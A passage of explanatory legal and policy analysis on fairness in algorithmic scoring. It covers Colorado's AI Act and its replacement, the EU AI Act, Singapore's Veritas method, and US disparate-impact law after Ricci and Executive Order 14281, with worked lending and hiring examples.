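Only some ways of narrowing a gap between groups require false outputs. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%, and one group has many applicants at 22%. If the predictions are correct, recording those applicants as 19% risks would be false. But the lender could instead raise the limit to 25% for everyone, which would change who gets a loan without changing any prediction. It could also adopt another model with a smaller gap and report that model's predictions unaltered, though they might be less precise.

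Some corrections make scores more accurate. The federal prison tool PATTERN overstated Black men's risk of general reoffending relative to white men's, so correcting the error would also narrow the gap between the two groups' scores. LinkedIn's scores matched actual results more closely after the company adjusted them separately for women and men. Accuracy has to be judged against a particular outcome, because a score that predicts arrests accurately may still predict crime poorly.

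The executive order's objection also doesn't account for the word "unlawful" in Colorado's definition. Disparate impact law allows some gaps, so a company would not have to remove every gap by falsifying sound predictions. The objection is stronger if it concerns excessive caution. A company that cannot tell which gaps are unlawful may alter accurate scores to be safe, and it is more likely to do so when the definition names no measure.

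### The lawsuit and the replacement law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued, among other things, that the act compelled speech and was unconstitutionally vague. The company objected that the legislature had not adequately defined "algorithmic discrimination" or "historical discrimination", and had left the attorney general to both write and enforce the rules. The penalty could reach $20,000 per violation.

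The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), it argued under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection that liability for disparate impact in effect compels companies to discriminate by race and sex to even out results. It also argued, on the same grounds, that the exemption for expanding diversity authorises intentional discrimination. No court ruled on either argument. On 27 April the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case at the parties' request, and the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI in the meantime.

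On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). A bipartisan committee had recommended the changes, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new law does not define algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the duty to prevent it, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, and no longer requires impact assessments. The 2024 act therefore produced no assessments that could have shown which measures companies would choose.

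In place of these duties, the new law gives individuals rights. A business must tell people that it uses automated technology in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a trained reviewer reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output.

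These rights can help when a record is wrong, but not when the record is correct and the formula weighs it badly, because the law does not require a business to correct scores or predictions. Loomis had much the same problem. Individual explanations also cannot reveal a gap between groups. If a lender refuses 40% of Black applicants and 25% of white applicants, each refused person may receive an accurate explanation without learning either figure. The law requires businesses to keep records for three years to show that they complied, but not to count decisions by group.

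Other discrimination laws still apply in Colorado. The replacement law sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and the businesses that use their products, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The Workday and SafeRent cases raised the related question of whether a software company is responsible for its customers' decisions. But people cannot sue for breaches of the new law's own rules. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 must first allow 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

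The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to an October draft and asked that businesses have at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final (Crenshaw, 2026, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The court's order gives xAI 28 days after the rules are final to seek an injunction, although the definition xAI challenged has been removed.

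### Examining data for bias under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses bias mainly through rules about data. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and some assessments of whether a person will reoffend. A company that trains a system for one of these uses must examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system.

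The act lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a high-risk system, subject to safeguards. Such data would be more reliable than the estimates of race that Upstart's monitor, Meta and LinkedIn had to use.

Developers who check their data still have to choose a fairness measure, because even a complete and accurate dataset can contain groups with different base rates, which put the measures in conflict. Developers may also disagree about whether the difference in base rates is itself a bias. Amsterdam reweighted its welfare data to remove such a difference, while the US Justice Department left it in PATTERN's data. Each could say it had examined its data and responded appropriately.

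Technical standards could narrow the choice. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and their work includes a draft on managing bias. Once the Commission has recognised a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. A standard that prescribed one measure could therefore settle in practice what the act leaves open, but companies would still have to choose if the standard let them pick from several measures and explain their choice.

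The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. In May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay, Goodwin reports. The prospect of that delay added to the pressure on Colorado to replace its own act.

### Singapore's Veritas method

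The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks and insurers, published principles for the use of AI in finance in 2018. One is that automated decisions should not systematically disadvantage any group unless the decisions can be justified. The principles are guidance, not law. To make them usable, the regulator formed a consortium with financial firms called Veritas, which published a method for assessing fairness in 2021 and tried it on credit scoring and marketing. The method has five parts:

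1. Describe what the system is for, whom it affects and what harms and benefits it could bring.
2. Examine the data and models for unintended bias.
3. Choose a measure of disadvantage and calculate it for the groups at risk.
4. Justify any use of personal attributes such as sex.
5. Monitor the system and review the results.

A hypothetical credit-scoring case shows how much depends on the third part. A bank tests a new model on 1,000 past borrowers. It decides that refusing people who would repay is the most serious harm, and records in advance that it will accept a gap of up to 3 percentage points between men and women.

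| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 600 | 400 |
| Repaid | 540 | 370 |
| Repaid, and the model would refuse them | 81 | 74 |
| False positive rate (a refusal counts as a flag) | 15% | 20% |
| All borrowers the model would approve | 489 | 308 |
| Approval rate | 81.5% | 77.0% |

The false positive rates differ by 5 percentage points, so the bank has to change the model or justify the gap. If it had chosen the four-fifths rule, it would have found an impact ratio of 0.94, which passes. The bank's written reasons for its choice of measure are therefore the most useful part of the exercise, because a regulator can ask why it preferred one measure to the other.

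Like other lenders' data, the table leaves out people the bank refused in the past. If the bank refused creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, the table understates the harm.

### Whether undefined duties trap companies

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) argue in *Fair-Enough AI* that laws and official guidelines of this kind set a trap. Lawmakers ask for accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias without saying which should give way when they conflict, then criticise particular tools for failing on one of them. Bambauer and Zarsky count the EU AI Act among these laws because it neither sets minimum levels for its duties nor ranks them.

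To illustrate the problem, they describe a court choosing among three pretrial tools. The first is fairly accurate overall but more often overstates the risk posed by Black and male defendants. The second spreads its errors evenly but makes slightly more of them for everyone. The third is as accurate as the first and spreads its errors as evenly as the second, but it uses more sensitive personal data. None of the official frameworks they reviewed would settle which tool the court should buy, and a critic could fault any choice.

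Bambauer and Zarsky's main example of after-the-fact criticism is the comparison of loan prices for graduates of Howard University and New York University that led to Upstart's monitorship. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* presented it as a case of algorithmic discrimination. Bambauer and Zarsky raise two questions that the Blueprint left unanswered. One is whether the charge would stand if Howard graduates paid the same as graduates of a mostly white college with similar career prospects, which concerns whether the model responds to race or to earnings. The other concerns calibration, and asks whether it matters if Black borrowers default less often than white borrowers on the same terms.

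The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights described a medical algorithm that used past spending on care to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients had received less care for the same illness, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Predicting illness more directly could make it more accurate and less biased, without a trade-off between the two.

Where the law has not set priorities, Bambauer and Zarsky would accept almost any conscientious, well-considered choice as "fair enough", provided the tool is not needlessly bad on any measure. They also propose that institutions first ask whether to rank people at all, because a lottery or a queue may be fairer when predictions are poor.

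Their criticism applies only partly to Colorado's 2024 act. The act presumed that companies had taken reasonable care if they followed its procedures, and its definition of discrimination relied on existing law. A general law also has good reason to leave the measure open, because the right measure depends on the decision. False positive rates suit face recognition in a shop, for example, but employers and lenders cannot calculate them. If Colorado's legislature had required equal error rates for all eight kinds of decision in the act, it would have required many figures that do not exist. The institution using the score knows more than the legislature about the decision and the available data, and it has to justify the result.

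An institution that chooses its own fairness measure can pick one that makes its model look fair. In Amsterdam's first test, the welfare model looked biased against Dutch applicants by one measure and against non-Dutch applicants by three others. A written justification is much more useful if the institution commits to a measure before it sees the results and lets outsiders read its reasons.

Under the proviso about needless faults, a company that wants to show its tool is not needlessly biased has to look for another that narrows the gap between groups without reducing accuracy or sacrificing anything else the company values. This resembles a lender's search for a less discriminatory alternative. It takes data on each group's results, which Colorado's new law does not require anyone to collect.

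## Limits on adjusting scores by group and the retreat from disparate-impact liability

For decades, American law gave institutions a reason to narrow gaps between groups by making them liable for disparate impact, but its ban on disparate treatment limited how they could do it. The usual way to equalize error rates is to set a different cut-off for each group, which is illegal for employment tests and legally risky in most other settings if the groups are racial. Since April 2025, the federal government has been removing the incentive to narrow gaps by repealing many of its disparate-impact rules and arguing that much of this liability is unconstitutional.

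### The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores

In the 1980s the federal employment service reported some applicants' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group. If a raw score was higher than those of 70% of Black test takers but only 45% of white ones, an employer would see 70 for a Black applicant with that score and 45 for a white applicant with the same score. Congress ended this practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

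Suppose an employer learned that a pass mark of 70 rejected 20% of capable white applicants and 40% of capable Black applicants. Lowering the mark to 65 for Black applicants alone might equalise these error rates, but the Act forbids it. The Act allows the employer to lower the mark for everyone, which would reject fewer capable people in both groups but probably leave a gap between their error rates.

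The ban may leave room for methods that change who gets considered without changing anyone's score. Wisconsin's civil service used "expanded certification", which added candidates from under-represented groups to the list of names sent to a hiring manager. The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) found no clear sign that Congress had meant to outlaw this when it banned different cut-offs, and quoted Senator Edward Kennedy's description of a cut-off as the minimum passing score. LinkedIn's re-ranking of search results resembles expanded certification, but an old opinion from one state is weak support for the practice.

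Outside employment, the limits depend on the type of institution and the trait it uses. A lender that set separate cut-offs by race would commit disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Public agencies must comply with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and courts uphold their racial classifications only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Oregon's child protection agency used cut-offs by race despite the risk of a constitutional challenge. Courts apply a less demanding test to classifications by sex, which helps explain why federal prisons can score men and women separately.

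### What *Ricci* and *Students for Fair Admissions* decided

New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well, most of them white, then sued for disparate treatment.

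In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the New Haven firefighters. It held that an employer may discard test results because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A low impact ratio is not enough without strong evidence that the test is unrelated to the job or that the employer has refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. New Haven had strong evidence of neither. The Court linked this standard to the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by race, since an employer that may not rescore a test by race should not be free to scrap it for the same purpose.

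In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully used race in admissions. It found their goals too vague for a court to measure, and objected that the programmes had no end point and disadvantaged some applicants because of their race. The ruling rested on the Constitution and Title VI, which bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal funds, so it did not directly change the rules for private employers or lenders. But it makes separate cut-offs by race much harder for a public agency to defend. A general commitment to equity, like the one Oregon's researchers cited, would probably not be enough to justify them.

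### Testing, choosing and scoring with group data

Neither ruling stops an institution from knowing how its scores affect different groups. The legal risk depends on how it uses that knowledge.

| Use of group data | Example | Does a person's score depend on their group? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | New York City's bias audits | No | Generally lawful |
| Choosing between models | The search for an alternative to Upstart's model | No | Disputed |
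| Scoring a person | Oregon's cut-offs by race | Yes | Banned for employment tests and hard to defend elsewhere when the trait is race |

The argument that choosing between models is lawful starts from the fact that the chosen model applies one formula to everyone. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court also distinguished discarding a test from designing one. While designing a test, an employer may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. New Haven's firefighters had studied for months and taken an exam they expected to count, but nobody has a comparable claim to one of several draft models that a developer tried on old data.

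Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, also supports the practice. An employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The employer must compare outcomes by group to find out whether such an alternative exists, and it would be strange if adopting one violated the same statute.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel makes the fullest official case against this view in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). It argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, because members of some group are "balanced down". In the earlier hiring example, replacing the first test with an equally predictive one raised the number of Black applicants hired from 105 to 123 and lowered the number of white applicants hired from 250 to 232.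 The employer knew these totals when it chose the test, though it never looked at an individual's race. A developer who tests hundreds of models until one reaches a target ratio is arguably closer to New Haven than to someone designing an exam.

The objection is persuasive against searching for a fixed racial result, but as a general rule it conflicts with the rest of the opinion. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support an inference of discrimination. If so, adopting that alternative must sometimes be lawful, even when the employer found it by comparing racial outcomes. For its claim about race-neutral steps, the opinion cites a 2026 ruling on voting districts and a justice's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, neither of which concerned the choice of a hiring test.

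An employer therefore has a stronger legal defense when the alternative predicts at least as well, because it can say that it removed an unnecessary barrier. That explanation is harder to make if the employer gave up accuracy to narrow the gap. By that standard, Upstart would have taken a greater legal risk with Model 4 than with Model 2.

### The housing department's defence for predictive models

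While these limits on closing gaps between groups developed, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried to reduce liability for disparate impact. Its 2013 rule set out a three-step test for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. In 2019 HUD proposed special defences for algorithms. A lender or landlord could, for example, show that no input was a close substitute for a protected trait, or that it was using a recognised industry model as intended.

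The final rule of September 2020 replaced these with a broader defence for any practice meant to predict an outcome. A defendant had to show that the prediction served a valid interest and that the predicted outcome had no disparate impact on the protected group compared with similarly situated people outside it. The defence failed if the plaintiff could identify a less discriminatory practice that achieved the same result without materially greater cost.

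HUD illustrated the defence with a lending example. If a model were too strict towards one group, the members it approved should default less often than other borrowers. If they defaulted as often or more often, the lender could argue that the model was not too strict. This tests predictive parity among approved applicants, and it can miss serious errors. In the invented case below, a model overstates the risk of 400 Black applicants, so the lender refuses them while approving white applicants who are just as likely to default.

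| Actual risk of default | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600, all approved | 100, all approved |
| 5% | None | 500, all approved |
| 8% | 400, all approved | 400, all refused |
| Approval rate | 100% | 60% |
| Default rate among those approved | 4.4% | 4.5% |

The lender would pass the test in HUD's example because approved Black borrowers default slightly more often than approved white borrowers. Yet it approves white applicants with an 8% risk of default and rejects Black applicants whose risk is above 5%. This difference doesn't show up in the average default rates because many approved white applicants are very safe. The rule's reference to "similarly situated" people might have let a court require a narrower comparison, but HUD's example didn't require one.

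The defence never took effect, because a federal court in Massachusetts suspended the rule in October 2020, finding that HUD had probably not justified such large changes. HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023, then proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rules. HUD (2026) reasoned that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute and should develop the doctrine themselves. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, notes that the deletion would leave courts without a codified test. It also would not give lenders and landlords the predictive-model defence.

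### Executive Order 14281 and the federal agencies

HUD's proposal carried out Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies had to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that relied on the theory. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, objects in *Trump's Executive Order* that this meant asking courts to lift remedies plaintiffs had already won.

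The order justified the policy by claiming that any difference in outcomes creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. That misdescribes the three-step legal test, and *Ricci* is a counterexample. New Haven's exam produced a ratio far below 0.80, yet the Supreme Court found no strong basis for expecting the city to lose a disparate-impact case. The order's argument about incentives is more plausible, since a cautious employer may abandon a sound test to avoid the cost of defending it.

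In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The rules applied to recipients of the department's grants, including police forces, courts and prison systems. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under such rules, so only the federal government could enforce them. The repeal therefore leaves defendants and prisoners who object to a risk score with no disparate-impact claim under Title VI against these recipients.

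Other agencies followed. The Transportation Department announced a similar repeal in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory based on their effects alone, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's change to Regulation B applied the same policy to credit.

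In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion reinterpreted the statute instead of repealing a rule. It would limit disparate-impact claims in these ways:

- An employer has to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and similar procedures count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job.
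- The person suing has to prove that the particular practice, and not some other factor, caused the gap.
- The person suing also has to identify an alternative that works equally well at no greater cost. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", that alone does not justify overriding the employer's choice.

The last condition would defeat many claims based on alternative models. Upstart and its monitor spent more than three years examining the company's model and still disagreed about whether a slightly less accurate one was good enough. If a court applied the opinion's reasoning to a similar dispute over hiring software, such a disagreement alone would favour the company.

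The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) acted quickly on the opinion, which had attacked its affirmative action guidelines. It rescinded the guidelines on 6 July, according to the law firm Ogletree. In October, it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The commission's regulatory agenda projected that a final rule ending its use of the Uniform Guidelines would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review reports that the commission did not expect the rule to change how other agencies apply the Uniform Guidelines.

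A less prominent proposal could make gaps between groups harder to find. On 21 July the EEOC voted to propose ending the workforce reports by race and sex that private employers with 100 or more workers have filed for decades. The proposal would also end the related recordkeeping duties (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026, *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*). These reports cover employees, not applicants, so they were never enough to audit a hiring model. But an employer that doesn't have to collect such data may have little with which to test any fairness measure.

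### What remains in statutes, private suits and state rules

Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact suits. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, as published by the EEOC, lists such suits among its purposes. The Justice Department opinion binds only the commission that requested it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. HUD's point about deference also applies to the administration's new, narrower readings, which judges need not accept either.

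The opinion expressly leaves age discrimination aside because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect category like race. It therefore offers Workday little help against the age claim, the most advanced part of that case. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) recounts that the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing by five votes to four in 2015. The Court also warned that liability based solely on a statistical gap would raise serious constitutional questions, so a later court could narrow the claims without abolishing them.

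Several states have kept or strengthened their own rules. California's regulations on automated decision systems in employment took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep the systems' data for four years and make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in discrimination cases. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover employment, housing and lending, including the use of automated tools. In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, according to the fair housing group NFHA (2026).

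Executive Order 14281 also directed the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes. Until a court or Congress settles the question, a national employer still has reason to look for gaps between groups. The 1991 ban also applies in California and New Jersey, so an employer there may have to reduce a gap but cannot use separate cut-offs for each group to do so.

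### Whether accuracy becomes the default

The stated aim of Executive Order 14281 was to restore "meritocracy", and according to a later order, Colorado's AI Act pushes models towards false results. Together, the orders suggest that institutions would use the most accurate score if there were no disparate-impact liability. Commercial incentives give this some support, since a lender that misjudges risk loses money. Upstart defended small differences in accuracy because its investors cared about them.

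A company profits from its model's overall accuracy, which errors about a small group hardly affect. Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of people in a group that makes up 5% of applicants, and about 15% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 15.75%. Halving the errors in the smaller group would lower that rate by only 0.75 percentage points, which may not repay the cost of finding out what went wrong.

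The law does not supply the missing incentive either. The ban on disparate treatment restricts the reasons for a decision but does not require predictions to be good. In employment, the main requirement for evidence was the validation duty in the Uniform Guidelines, which the Office of Legal Counsel calls unlawful. The office's complaint about the burden is reasonable, since a study comparing scores with job performance has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. But under the presumption in its opinion, an employer never has to check whether high scorers do better work.

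The law protects calibration within each group even less. Duties to check it come from statutes such as the First Step Act, which requires annual reviews of the federal prison tool, and the Canadian statute in *Ewert*. Without such a statute, an institution that finds its score overstates one group's risk can usually keep using the score unchanged. An equal protection claim must show that officials acted at least partly because of a harmful effect on the group, and showing that they knew about the effect is not enough.

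The 1991 ban can even prevent employers from making a test more accurate. Suppose 50% of the men and 65% of the women who score 60 on a hiring test later do the job well. The scores therefore underpredict women's performance, and the simplest correction is to adjust them by sex, much as LinkedIn did for its profile recommendations. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of gender in COMPAS because it promoted accuracy, but an employer cannot use that argument to justify adjusting test scores. The employer can look for other inputs that explain the difference or keep the less accurate scores.
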